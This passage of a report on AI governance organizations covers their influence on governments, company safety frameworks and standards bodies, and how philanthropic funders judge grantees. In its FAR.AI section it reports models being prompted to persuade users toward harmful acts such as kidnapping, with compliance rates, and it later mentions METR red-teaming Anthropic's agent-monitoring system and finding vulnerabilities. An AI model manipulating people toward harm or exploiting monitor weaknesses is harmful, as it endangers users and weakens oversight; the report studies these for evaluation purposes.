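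Kingdon's theory allows events and prepared ideas to matter together, and Founders Pledge partly agrees, since it treats the adequacy of the response as the open question. Comparing countries would be one way to test how much the ideas contributed. Every government learned of Mythos at about the same time, so the model itself can't explain why some acted differently from others. If governments with a developed proposal and an official who knew it acted sooner or in more detail than otherwise similar ones, that would be evidence that preparation mattered. The comparison will be rough, because governments differ in many other ways, and it will have to wait for documents. The framework under the June order was still unpublished in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

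### Measuring without a decade of hindsight

Founders Pledge expects "the next few years" to bring AI models that could help make catastrophic bioweapons or undermine human oversight. Funders who expect this cannot wait until 2036 to learn whether a 2026 grant changed how officials think.

The usual reply is that leading indicators, early signs that tend to come before influence, may be enough. An official might bring up an idea unprompted in a bellwether interview, or a government body might adopt a technical component. For example, Founders Pledge reports that the Commerce Department's AI centre adopted the EvalEval Coalition's data format for evaluation results. Founders Pledge gave the coalition, a research group, $63,000 for a public dashboard that came after the adoption, so the adoption is evidence about the coalition's ability but not yet about the grant.

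Leading indicators can mislead, as they did in 2023. At the hearing in May, Senator Lindsey Graham asked Altman whether companies should need a licence for powerful AI tools. "We've been calling for this," Altman replied, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, and both wanted a new agency to issue the licences. A funder who judged ideas by their reception in hearings would have backed licensing. Congress created no such agency, and the 2026 order disclaims mandatory licensing, although Conner describes the system that has developed since as licensing in practice. The compute threshold, by contrast, was in force within seven months of Matheny's testimony. The president could impose it under an existing law, while a licensing agency needed an act of Congress. In these two cases, an idea's readiness for implementation was a better sign than its reception in hearings, but two cases can't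 establish a general pattern.

A larger test would take few resources. Researchers could list 50 AI policy proposals published in 2022 and 2023 and record whether each had legal wording, support in both parties, a sponsor in government, or an existing government power to act on it at the end of 2023. They would then check which proposals governments had adopted by 2026. The people recording the early signs should not know the outcomes. Three years is long enough because AI policy has moved quickly.

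The test would reveal little about the slow change that Weiss described, and whether that matters depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Suppose one grant would shift officials' thinking over 15 years, with a benefit of 10 if such AI takes longer than that to arrive and 0 if it arrives sooner. Another grant would bring a quick benefit of 4 in either case. The slow grant is better only if the chance of a wait longer than 15 years is above 40 percent. A funder who is unsure of the timing has reason to fund both kinds of work, and should not drop the slow kind merely because its results come late.

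## Influence on AI developers and standards bodies

An AI company can change how it tests or releases a model without waiting for a legislature, so AI governance research organizations often take proposals directly to frontier developers. They also try to influence technical standards, which are mostly voluntary but which regulators may write into law. Many companies publish numbered versions of their safety policies, so an evaluator looking for signs of influence can compare each version line by line with earlier recommendations. But unlike legislators, executives do not debate in public, and they can easily drop a commitment.

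### How frontier safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a company's published commitment to tie its safeguards to its models' dangerous capabilities. For example, if tests show that a model could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, the company must have stronger protections in place before it goes further. METR, a California nonprofit that mainly tests AI models, developed the idea in 2023, when it was called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time.

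Anthropic's announcement of its responsible scaling policy credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. Anthropic published the policy on 19 September 2023, a week before ARC Evals published its own general description of such policies, so an evaluator who compared only publication dates would miss this evidence. The credit is strong evidence that ARC Evals contributed, since companies rarely credit others for their own ideas. However, Anthropic also had an incentive to give it, because a link to an outside evaluator made the policy look more credible.

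OpenAI published a frontier AI safety framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares frameworks that twelve companies had published by March 2025. It lists nine features that recur in them, including oversight from inside and outside the company and a process for updating the policy. The frameworks also differ, with Nvidia and Cohere emphasizing risks in particular fields of use and xAI and Magic relying heavily on benchmark scores.

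METR may be responsible for some of the similarity between companies' frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* collects the frameworks, links to example drafts METR wrote, and offers help to developers working on their own. Companies could also have copied one another. Unusual wording that appeared first in METR's drafts and later in a company's framework would help settle the question.

### Rival causes and broken promises

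The timing suggests that companies published safety policies in large part because governments asked them to. The UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and roughly half of the twelve frameworks appeared around that deadline. METR may still have influenced these companies indirectly, because governments asked for much the same kind of policy that it had described.

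Companies also had their own reasons to adopt frameworks. A framework required little of them while no model had reached a dangerous threshold, and it reassured customers, staff and officials. It could also influence later rules. GovAI describes the frameworks as a foundation for California's SB-53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A company that expected regulation would prefer a law that required what it was already doing, though some critics suspect that companies aimed to avoid a law altogether.

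The pause commitment is a good test of these explanations because keeping it could have been very expensive. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic said its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Firstpost, it told Business Insider that it did so because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In its own announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that two years of experience had shown the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

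Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) had a precedent at OpenAI, which in April 2025 reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. Version 3.0 includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors, recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports and outside review of those reports. These measures are much less burdensome than halting work on a new model. Anthropic kept revising the policy, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

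Self-interest and the absence of binding rules therefore explain what became of the pause better than METR's arguments do. An organization that counted Anthropic's pause as a success in 2023 could no longer do so. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many close outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments. The case for METR's influence is stronger on the general form of the frameworks, which has lasted.

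Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and explain any material change. A new framework is therefore weak evidence that anyone persuaded the company to adopt it. An evaluator has to look for provisions that go beyond the legal minimum and find out who recommended them.

Federal AI policy still relies mainly on developers' promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which centres on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

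### FAR.AI and Gemini

A nonprofit called FAR.AI has one of the more measurable claims to have changed a company's conduct, because it ran the same kind of test before and after. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, measured how willing AI models were to argue for harmful beliefs and acts. Their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, has three parts:

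1. The researchers instruct the model under test to persuade a user of a statement. They used 600 statements in six categories, from harmless opinions about cake to encouragement of kidnapping.
2. A second model plays the user, who starts with a view on the statement and replies to the arguments.
3. A third model, which takes no part in the conversation, judges whether the first one tried to persuade.

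The accompanying paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), measures models' attempts to persuade rather than their success. This avoids the ethical problem of testing on real people whether a model can talk them into terrorism. Many models that refused direct requests for help with a crime would readily urge someone else to commit it.

FAR.AI disclosed its results to Google, which quickly began working on the problem. By August 2025, the latest version of Gemini 2.5 attempted persuasion on extreme topics at a rate more than 50 percentage points lower than versions FAR.AI had tested earlier. According to the 2026 grant report from Founders Pledge, Google also built its own manipulation evaluations after the disclosure. Founders Pledge gave FAR.AI $500,000 for evaluations to support the EU AI Office, so both accounts come from organizations with an interest in the work's success.

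Google's own publications confirm that the evaluations exist, but not that FAR.AI's work led to them. In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described new evaluations in which researchers explicitly prompted models to manipulate people's beliefs and behaviour. However, Google DeepMind researchers had already tested Gemini for persuasion in 2024, and Google added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025, a month after FAR.AI published. Such a revision probably took longer than a month to prepare. Emails between the two organizations, or an internal Google document that cited FAR.AI's results as the reason for a change, would settle whether FAR.AI influenced Google.

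The improvement also did not last. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every harmful request, compared with 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compliance rates varied widely across successive Gemini Pro releases, with no overall trend. A 50-point fall between two of those releases may therefore be a poor guide to the next one, and comparing a different pair could have shown a rise.

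Some of the retest's results depended on its settings. Gemini 3 Pro attempted harmful persuasion in about 90 percent of cases when it used little reasoning before answering and about 25 percent when it used a lot. Removing two sentences from the instructions, including one that called the exercise a research study, brought the rate to 75 percent. Google's safety report also found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models, so FAR.AI's test is not the only evidence of the regression.

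OpenAI and Anthropic are a rough comparison group for Google. Claude 4 Opus attempted persuasion on about 30 percent of the worst topics in 2025, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 were close to zero. FAR.AI reports a private disclosure only to Google. The other two companies may have reacted to the published results, or they may have been improving their models' refusals anyway. If the second explanation is right, Gemini's temporary fall in persuasion attempts could also have had causes other than FAR.AI. At most, the evidence supports the conclusion that FAR.AI's disclosure probably prompted a quick fix that did not carry over to the next model.

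### EvalEval and CAISI

The other claim concerns the EvalEval Coalition's data format, a standard way to record AI test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) explains why one is needed. The LLaMA 65B model had reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge benchmark because the testers used different software.

The coalition's format, or schema, records who ran a test, which model they used and how they accessed it, what settings they chose, and how to read the score. A record can also include the model's individual answers. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 gave informal comments. By May 2026 the shared database held more than 200,000 results, originally in 31 different formats. About 98 percent of those results lack the name of the platform that ran the model, which shows the need for a common format.

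Founders Pledge's claim that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) adopted the schema is plausible but unconfirmed. Founders Pledge gives no date, document or description of use. Neither the main text of the paper by Batzner and colleagues nor IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* mentions CAISI, although a government user would have helped promote the project.

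"Adopted" could mean that CAISI requires the format from everyone who sends it results, or that one of its engineers stores files that way. Each record in the public database names its source, so an outsider could check for records from CAISI. NIST, the federal standards agency that houses CAISI, has also drafted guidance on running automated benchmarks, according to ExecutiveGov. A reference to the schema in that guidance, or use of the schema's distinctive field names, would be good evidence of uptake, but a general recommendation to record the settings would not, because any competent tester would suggest it.

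Even confirmed adoption would not show whether CAISI's work had improved. Evaluators could check whether CAISI can now compare results it previously could not, or avoid repeating tests others have already run.

### How standards bodies work

Standards are slower and more formal than company policies. Three sets of bodies matter most for AI:

| Body | Who writes the text | How an outside organization takes part | What the public can see |
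|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Agency staff | Comments on public drafts, or joins a consortium | Drafts, final text and often the comments |
| ISO and IEC, the global bodies | Experts whom national standards bodies nominate | Joins through its national body | Final text, usually for a fee |
| CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies | Experts from national bodies, at the European Commission's request | Joins through its national body, or as a recognized partner organization | The Commission's request and the final text |

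NIST usually publishes a draft, invites comments and then issues a final version, which companies don't have to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced one such draft, on measuring how much a system helps people do things they otherwise couldn't, which was open for comment from 24 November to 22 February. NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that private standards bodies use as a starting point, so a comment to NIST can affect an international standard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commented on a zero draft about testing AI systems. An evaluator could check which of the Chamber's recommendations appear in the next version.

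SC 42, a joint committee of ISO and IEC, handles AI standards. A national body proposes a project, a working group of experts drafts the text, and member countries comment and vote at several stages. The process often takes about three years. Each country has one vote, so a think tank's view counts only if its national body supports it.

The European process has more legal force. A joint CEN-CENELEC committee, JTC 21, writes standards for the requirements that the AI Act places on high-risk systems. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Changing a few words in such a standard can therefore matter more than publishing a widely cited report. The committee missed its original 2025 deadline, which left companies and regulators without standards they had expected to use. Until a standard for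 general-purpose models is available, companies can rely on the code of practice, which a GovAI director helped draft.

### Measuring influence on a standard

Committee membership is the easiest measure to verify, but like a placement in government, it shows only access. According to METR, it belongs to a NIST consortium and gives technical help to the European AI Office. These roles are evidence of trust, but they do not show that METR changed any particular clause. Attendance at events is weaker evidence still. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of ten government AI institutes completed its first guidance on testing at a July 2026 meeting, which companies and civil society groups also attended. Attending the meeting where the guidance was completed does not show that a guest contributed to it.

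Submitted comments are better evidence because they have dates and exact wording. ISO's standard form has a row for each comment, with columns for the clause, the type of comment, the proposed replacement text and the committee's response. Few legislatures keep such a clear record of why they accepted or rejected a suggestion. But the forms usually identify the national body, not the organization behind the comment, and committees keep them confidential, so the organization would have to supply its own copies.

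A count of accepted comments also needs a baseline. A think tank that gets 12 of its 30 comments accepted has done no better than average if the committee accepts 40 percent of all comments. If nine of the 12 corrected grammar or cross-references, only three could have changed what companies must do. The evaluator can then ask whether anyone else proposed those three changes.

Adopted wording is the strongest of these measures, but technical terms spread easily, and several experts may propose the same sentence after discussing it in a meeting. Organizations can also contribute a test. In October 2026, Scale AI published a benchmark for judging the risks of AI in chemistry, the first from its partnership with CAISI (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026, which uses the office's newer acronym). If agencies use the benchmark, its designers will have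 influenced what counts as dangerous without writing any part of a standard.

Some standards work may soon move out of public view. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan their own standards body, without government oversight, and hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the talks to a July essay in which Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a body like the one that oversees American stockbrokers. To claim influence, a think tank that had recommended a similar body earlier would need evidence that Hassabis or his staff had read its work. Whether outsiders can measure influence on the new body will depend on whether it publishes drafts and comments.

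### Adoption on paper and changed conduct

The persuasion tests show how far a company's policy and its models' behaviour can diverge. Founders Pledge notes that Google is the only major developer whose framework formally tracks manipulation, yet Google's Gemini 3 Pro did far worse on FAR.AI's test than the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The comparison is imperfect because Google's framework covers dangerous abilities, while FAR.AI tested willingness. Still, a funder who ranked the three companies on manipulation by counting framework provisions would have put Google first.

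Some independent assessments of developers evaluate only their written commitments, while others come closer to examining their conduct. In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored only 52 percent. These scores measure the quality of the commitments, not whether companies keep them.

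Other studies rely on what companies disclose. A 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their voluntary commitments to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model, was 17 percent. That figure probably understates actual protection, because a company with good security would score badly if it published nothing about it.

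The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade developers on a wider range of practices. In its December 2025 index, no company scored above a C+. The group's views on AI may affect which practices it grades, but it publishes its indicators, so readers can reweight them. In July 2026, another outside review found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026).

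Evaluators whom companies let inside get the closest look at what those companies do. METR reports that in early 2026 one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Reading published policies could not have revealed them. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage. But a company chooses whether to admit an evaluator and what to show, and METR helped originate the policy under which Anthropic writes these reports. Companies have also given METR free access to models. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make evaluators' access produce useful results, now that several companies have promised it.

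Companies also report on themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding weaknesses in its defences against biological and chemical weapons misuse at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met the goal in October, almost three months before the target date. This claim is more testable than most because Anthropic set the goal, the comparison and the date in advance, but Anthropic also judged the result.

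Some evidence suggests that safety frameworks have changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter safety level because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. Two months later, OpenAI applied the stronger biological safeguards in its own framework to a new agent. Both companies might have added such protections without a framework, since an attack that used their model would have been ruinous for them. The frameworks most likely affected when they acted and how much they disclosed.

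Outsiders can test whether companies keep some promises by comparing release dates with publication dates. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's first safety documentation about three weeks later, although it had promised at the Seoul summit to be open about how it assessed risks. Repeating that check for every major release by every company that signed would take a few days. An organization that claims credit for a transparency commitment could publish the results each year, including for the companies it advises.

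## How philanthropic funders judge governance grantees

Funders must choose among AI governance research organizations long before anyone can trace a rule or a company's practice to a grant. Most major funders publish some account of how they choose, and several changed their procedures in 2026.

### Criteria, scores and recommenders

The fullest criteria are in Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work, which the funder issued when its name was still Open Philanthropy. Its staff consider six things:

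- Theory of change: whether the project has a plausible way of making a catastrophe from AI less likely or less severe.
- Track record: whether the applicant has run similar projects well, or shows signs of being able to.
- Strategic judgment: whether the applicant makes good decisions under uncertainty, explains its reasoning openly and pays attention to how large a problem is.
- Project risks: whether the applicant can pick out the failures that matter most.
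- Cost-effectiveness: whether the budget is reasonable, counting the time the project takes from other people.
- Scale: a new grantee usually starts with $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and may get more once there is evidence of success.

Staff weigh these criteria "holistically", without points or fixed weights. They judge a short first application mainly on theory of change, track record and strategic judgment, and they give most applicants no feedback at that stage. For research, they suggest asking whether any of the likely results would have concrete implications for strategy or policy, a test that a paper finding a proposal unworkable could pass.

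Coefficient Giving closed this call on 25 January 2026 and moved staff towards finding and filling gaps directly. It expects its governance giving to keep growing and will probably open another call, but has not said when. The call's criteria are still the best public guide to its thinking.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, asks more directly about counterfactual impact. According to Longview's *Grantmaking*, its staff ask early on what would happen if they did not recommend the grant, why it might fail and what harm it might do. If at least two of them think the opportunity is exceptional, the donor receives a written case for it, the best case against it, and quantitative predictions. For example, a prediction might give a 30 percent chance that a bill containing an institute's proposal will reach a committee vote within two years. Staff later compare the results with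 their expectations and ask whether they would make the grant again. Of the procedures described here, this one is the best designed for learning. But Longview writes the predictions for its donors and does not appear to publish them, so outsiders cannot tell how often they come true.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on a changing group of outside evaluators, whom it calls recommenders. Its main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The procedure, which the fund calls the S-Process, works roughly like this:

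1. Each recommender enters a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable the first dollars would be and how fast the value falls as the grant grows.
2. The recommenders discuss the applicants and revise their curves.
3. Tallinn enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money he wants each of them to direct.
4. Software combines all the curves into a list of grants, and Tallinn makes final adjustments.

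The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve recommenders in three groups recommended $34.33 million in grants. The main group of six looked for any kind of work that helps humanity survive and flourish. One group of three focused on preventing concentrations of power ("freedom"), and another group of three focused on sharing AI's benefits widely ("fairness"). Software also calculated what an average of all twelve would have funded.

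| Recommended in 2025 | Main group | Freedom group | Fairness group | Average of all twelve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLTR | $527,000 | $38,000 | $0 | $0 | $565,000 |
| GovAI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 | $756,000 |
| IAPS | $34,000 | $538,000 | $0 | $0 | $572,000 |

The three totals are fairly close, but each group put a different organization first. Part of the disagreement reflects the groups' different aims, and a recommender may have left an organization to others who liked it more. Even so, an organization that lost its grant because the fund had changed its recommenders could easily mistake the loss for a judgment of its work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the same three groups for 2026 and has an estimated $20 million to $40 million to give away across all its rounds. It requires recommenders to skim every application but not to evaluate each one fully.

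The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, had the most explicit numerical system. One fund manager investigated each application and scored it from -5 to +5, and others could add their own scores. The fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. The managers did not say what earned a point, but in *The grant decision boundary* they published lightly fictionalized examples of applications that had barely passed or failed, so that donors could see what their next dollar would probably fund. This was unusual, because most annual reports describe a funder's best grants, from which donors can learn little about what additional money would achieve.

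The fund closed in 2026. Caleb Parikh, who led it, gives several reasons in *Closing the LTFF*. Many other funders now support AI safety. Most of the fund's managers made grants part-time, and the managers had other work that seemed more valuable. Grants to individuals, for-profit companies and projects close to policy advocacy also caused legal difficulties for the charity that hosted the fund, and Parikh found that these difficulties limited what he would consider.

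Two successors to the old fund judge grants differently. The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team and a seed grant of about $1 million, and promises quarterly reports on what it funded and why, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026). Most of the old fund's remaining money will go through a platform that Oliver Habryka, one of its managers, announced in *Lightcone Commons* (2026). The platform extends the S-Process to several donors, who can read evaluations before committing money. Evaluators receive 2 percent of what donors give on their advice, so they are paid for persuading donors whether or not the grants turn out well, though donors can give larger budgets to people whose earlier grants did well.

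Founders Pledge still publishes its reasons for each grant. In the first half of 2026 it gave CLTR $100,000 for opinion polling, press work and coordinated messaging to defend Britain's AI safety institutions. It argued that political support for them had weakened, that they could be lost quickly, and that defending them would cost far less than rebuilding them. Publishing these claims lets readers dispute them, but the grant announcement doesn't include a forecast. If the UK's AI Security Institute still exists in 2028, Founders Pledge will not be able to show that the $100,000 helped unless it recorded how likely the institute was to survive without the grant.

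### Hits-based giving and the tobacco programme

Hits-based giving means accepting many failed grants for the sake of a few great successes. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, wrote that Open Philanthropy was open to funding work that was more than 90 percent likely to fail. If one grant in ten succeeds, that success has to be worth more than the cost of all ten. Coefficient Giving still cites historical cases to support this approach. The Rockefeller Foundation funded crop research that led to the Green Revolution, which many people credit with saving about a billion lives. Katharine McCormick funded early work on the contraceptive pill when the medical establishment avoided it, and the March of Dimes backed Jonas Salk's polio vaccine.

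These cases concern science. The closest parallel to AI governance is the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's campaign against smoking, which Open Philanthropy examined in an early blog post. From 1991 the foundation paid for research on tobacco policy, trained young researchers, founded the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and indirectly supported lobbying in the states. By 1993 it was spending about $20 million a year, but policy and smoking rates improved little until after 1996, so a funder that judged the programme after three years would probably have ended it.

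The foundation spent about $700 million, and its evaluation estimated that the work had reduced the number of smokers by between 5.3 million and 14.2 million. Taking 10 million as a middle figure, Open Philanthropy calculated a cost of about $70 per person, but warned that it had not checked the numbers. The evaluation's full range implies a cost of $49 to $132. The charities that Open Philanthropy's researchers rated most highly at the time saved a year of life for about $80. Quitting smoking can add several years, so the programme looked competitive with the best direct aid.

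The calculation attributes the whole estimated reduction in smoking to the foundation. Other factors also contributed in the same years, including the lawsuits that 46 states settled with the tobacco companies in 1998, after which cigarette prices rose. If half of the people counted in the reduction would have quit or never started smoking anyway, the cost doubles to $140.

A larger problem is that people know about the tobacco programme because it succeeded. Suppose each person it kept from smoking gained five years of life, so that the programme bought a year of life for $14. If the foundation, or others like it, had also run nine equally expensive policy campaigns that achieved nothing, the ten campaigns together would have cost $140 per year of life, well above the $80 for the best direct aid. Policy work would match direct aid if about one campaign in six succeeded. The argument for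 funding policy work therefore depends on the success rate, which funders can't work out from a list of successes.

Open Philanthropy asked experts including Frank Baumgartner, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt whether anyone had examined a large number of philanthropic attempts to change policy, and concluded that nobody had. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (2016), the researcher Peter Wildeford proposed a study of how often such attempts succeed and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. The sampling need not be difficult. Baumgartner's study of lobbying began with a sample of issues chosen without regard to who had won. A researcher could similarly draw 100 of a large foundation's policy grants from the 1990s at random and find out what became of each.

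Open Philanthropy was also optimistic because it had a rough impression that money goes further in policy than in direct aid or scientific research, since it takes less to become a significant player. This may have been true of AI governance in 2020, but it is less obviously true today, when groups such as Leading the Future spend heavily on elections.

### A rejected applicant's criticism

Jason Green-Lowe has written the most detailed criticism of how these funders decide. He ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that pressed Congress for AI safety rules. He published the last of his seven posts on the subject in June 2025, after Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had all turned the group down and it could no longer pay its staff.

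Green-Lowe objects most to judgements that nobody can check. He reprinted the email in which Open Philanthropy rejected his group. The funder praised the group's policy ideas, doubted its political skill, and said that its counterfactual impact did not clear an especially high bar for organizations of its legal type. Open Philanthropy did not say how high the bar was, and by Green-Lowe's count it addressed at most three of its six published criteria. In its own email, Longview gave no reason except that it had found more promising opportunities.

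He proposes written scoring rubrics, which he used for five years while helping to run competitions for homelessness grants in the western United States. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored whatever was hard to count, and everyone could see the results. A funder could still overrule the score but would have to explain why in writing.

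Green-Lowe also argues that grantmakers in this field cannot learn from experience in the usual way. A funder of malaria programmes can see whether malaria falls, but a funder of AI governance may never find out which grants lowered the risk of a catastrophe, or may find out too late. He thinks that without this feedback, grantmakers come to favour people like themselves. He counts about three researchers for every advocate in American AI governance and, on the grantmaking teams, about four people with research backgrounds for every political advocate. In his view, the field already has a dozen good ideas but nobody to turn them into bills and get them passed.

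The grantmakers' replies are public mainly through Green-Lowe's account. One said that explicit targets would invite gaming, since a group scored on its meetings with congressional offices would arrange hundreds of useless ones, an example of Goodhart's law. Green-Lowe answers that a funder can also score the quality of the meetings, and that restaurants can't easily fake a clean kitchen for an inspector. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a clean kitchen is part of what the inspector wants, just as an apartment is what a homeless person needs, while a meeting with an aide is at most a step towards a better law.

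Others told Green-Lowe that there is no substitute for judgement. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund had once suggested comparing grants by "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too unreliable to use. Green-Lowe replies that a rough estimate with honest error bars is better than none. He adds that if grantmakers cannot estimate even the order of magnitude, they cannot choose between projects either, and should fund every plausible project in the most effective category, which he takes to be advocacy. But deciding which category is most effective requires the same kind of estimate.

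He had a stake in the argument, since his group would have received money if funders had accepted it, and he had just lost his organization because of the decisions he was judging. Tax rules, as well as grantmakers' tastes, affect the ratio of researchers to advocates. Donors to American lobbying organizations get less favourable tax treatment than donors to charities, and Open Philanthropy gave this as a reason for its high bar. Parikh's account of legal trouble over grants close to policy suggests that the obstacle is real, and he had no reason to defend Open Philanthropy's decision. The ratio also does not show how much another advocate would add, since one effective lobbyist may be able to use the work of many researchers.

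Green-Lowe makes the best argument for scoring only in passing, when he writes that a funder should check afterwards whether its methods led it to the right prediction. Suppose a funder scores every applicant from 1 to 5 on each of Coefficient Giving's six criteria, and keeps the scores private so that nobody can tailor an application to them. Three years later, it can see whether the grantees with high scores for strategic judgment did better than the rest. If they didn't, it should stop relying on its assessments of strategic judgment. With a holistic decision, the funder could check only the decision as a whole, not its assessment on each criterion.

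Some of what Green-Lowe asked for has happened. He wanted grantmakers with political experience, and Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, to lead its AI policy work there. A think tank founder, however, is closer to the research side of Green-Lowe's ratio than to the campaigners he had in mind. Longview's job advert *US AI Policy Grantmaker* describes a post alongside its own policy team in Washington. None of the main funders appears to have published a scoring rubric.

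### A billion dollars a year

Much more money now passes through these procedures. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Emily Oehlsen, the funder's president, reports AI commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026. The funder committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. In March, its chief executive, Alexander Berger, had warned in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year.

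It is unclear how much of this money goes to governance. Oehlsen describes the totals as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work" and does not mention policy. Berger's letter puts technical safety at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, which leaves $122 million and $194 million for everything else. Green-Lowe estimated Open Philanthropy's governance giving at more than $100 million a year. If he was right, the totals probably include governance, because otherwise the whole remainder would have gone to security and training programmes. Oehlsen's examples also include a $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and does not develop safety techniques. But she gives no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell whether funding for governance organizations is growing too.

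The totals are also commitments, and some cover several years. Epoch AI's grant runs for three years, and a grant of more than $70 million to the technical research group Redwood Research runs for two. While giving is growing, yearly spending will therefore be lower than yearly commitments.

Coefficient Giving now makes grants faster, partly because it has shortened its investigations and typically requires active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated the grant. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an institute drawing mathematicians into AI safety. Its grants have also grown. Resolution, a new AI alignment research organization, received $160 million, nearly as much as the funder had committed to all its AI work in 2024.

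Oehlsen argues that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, so money that waits for better evidence may come too late. She adds that organizations need time to hire and plan before larger donations reach them. The size of those donations is uncertain. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, provided that Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Some of that money would pay for independent scrutiny of the same companies, and the funding would shrink if their share prices fell.

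Giving money quickly leaves a funder less time to learn from its grants. In the governance call, Coefficient Giving's rule was to start small and renew at a larger scale after seeing results. More than $1 billion in 2026 would be about two-thirds of everything it has committed to AI since the start of 2024, and hardly any of those grants can have shown results yet. A few very large grants also fit hits-based giving less well than many small ones, because the approach depends on making enough separate bets for some to succeed.

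The value of evaluating past grants depends on how much money a funder still has to spend. If a careful review costs $5 million and improves the next $1 billion of grants by even 1 percent, it is worth $10 million. If a funder expects to do most of its useful giving in the next two years, a five-year review will come too late to guide most of that giving, but a review that checks six-month predictions can still help. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to evaluate quickly but only a weak reason to skip evaluation.

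### What funders know about their past grants

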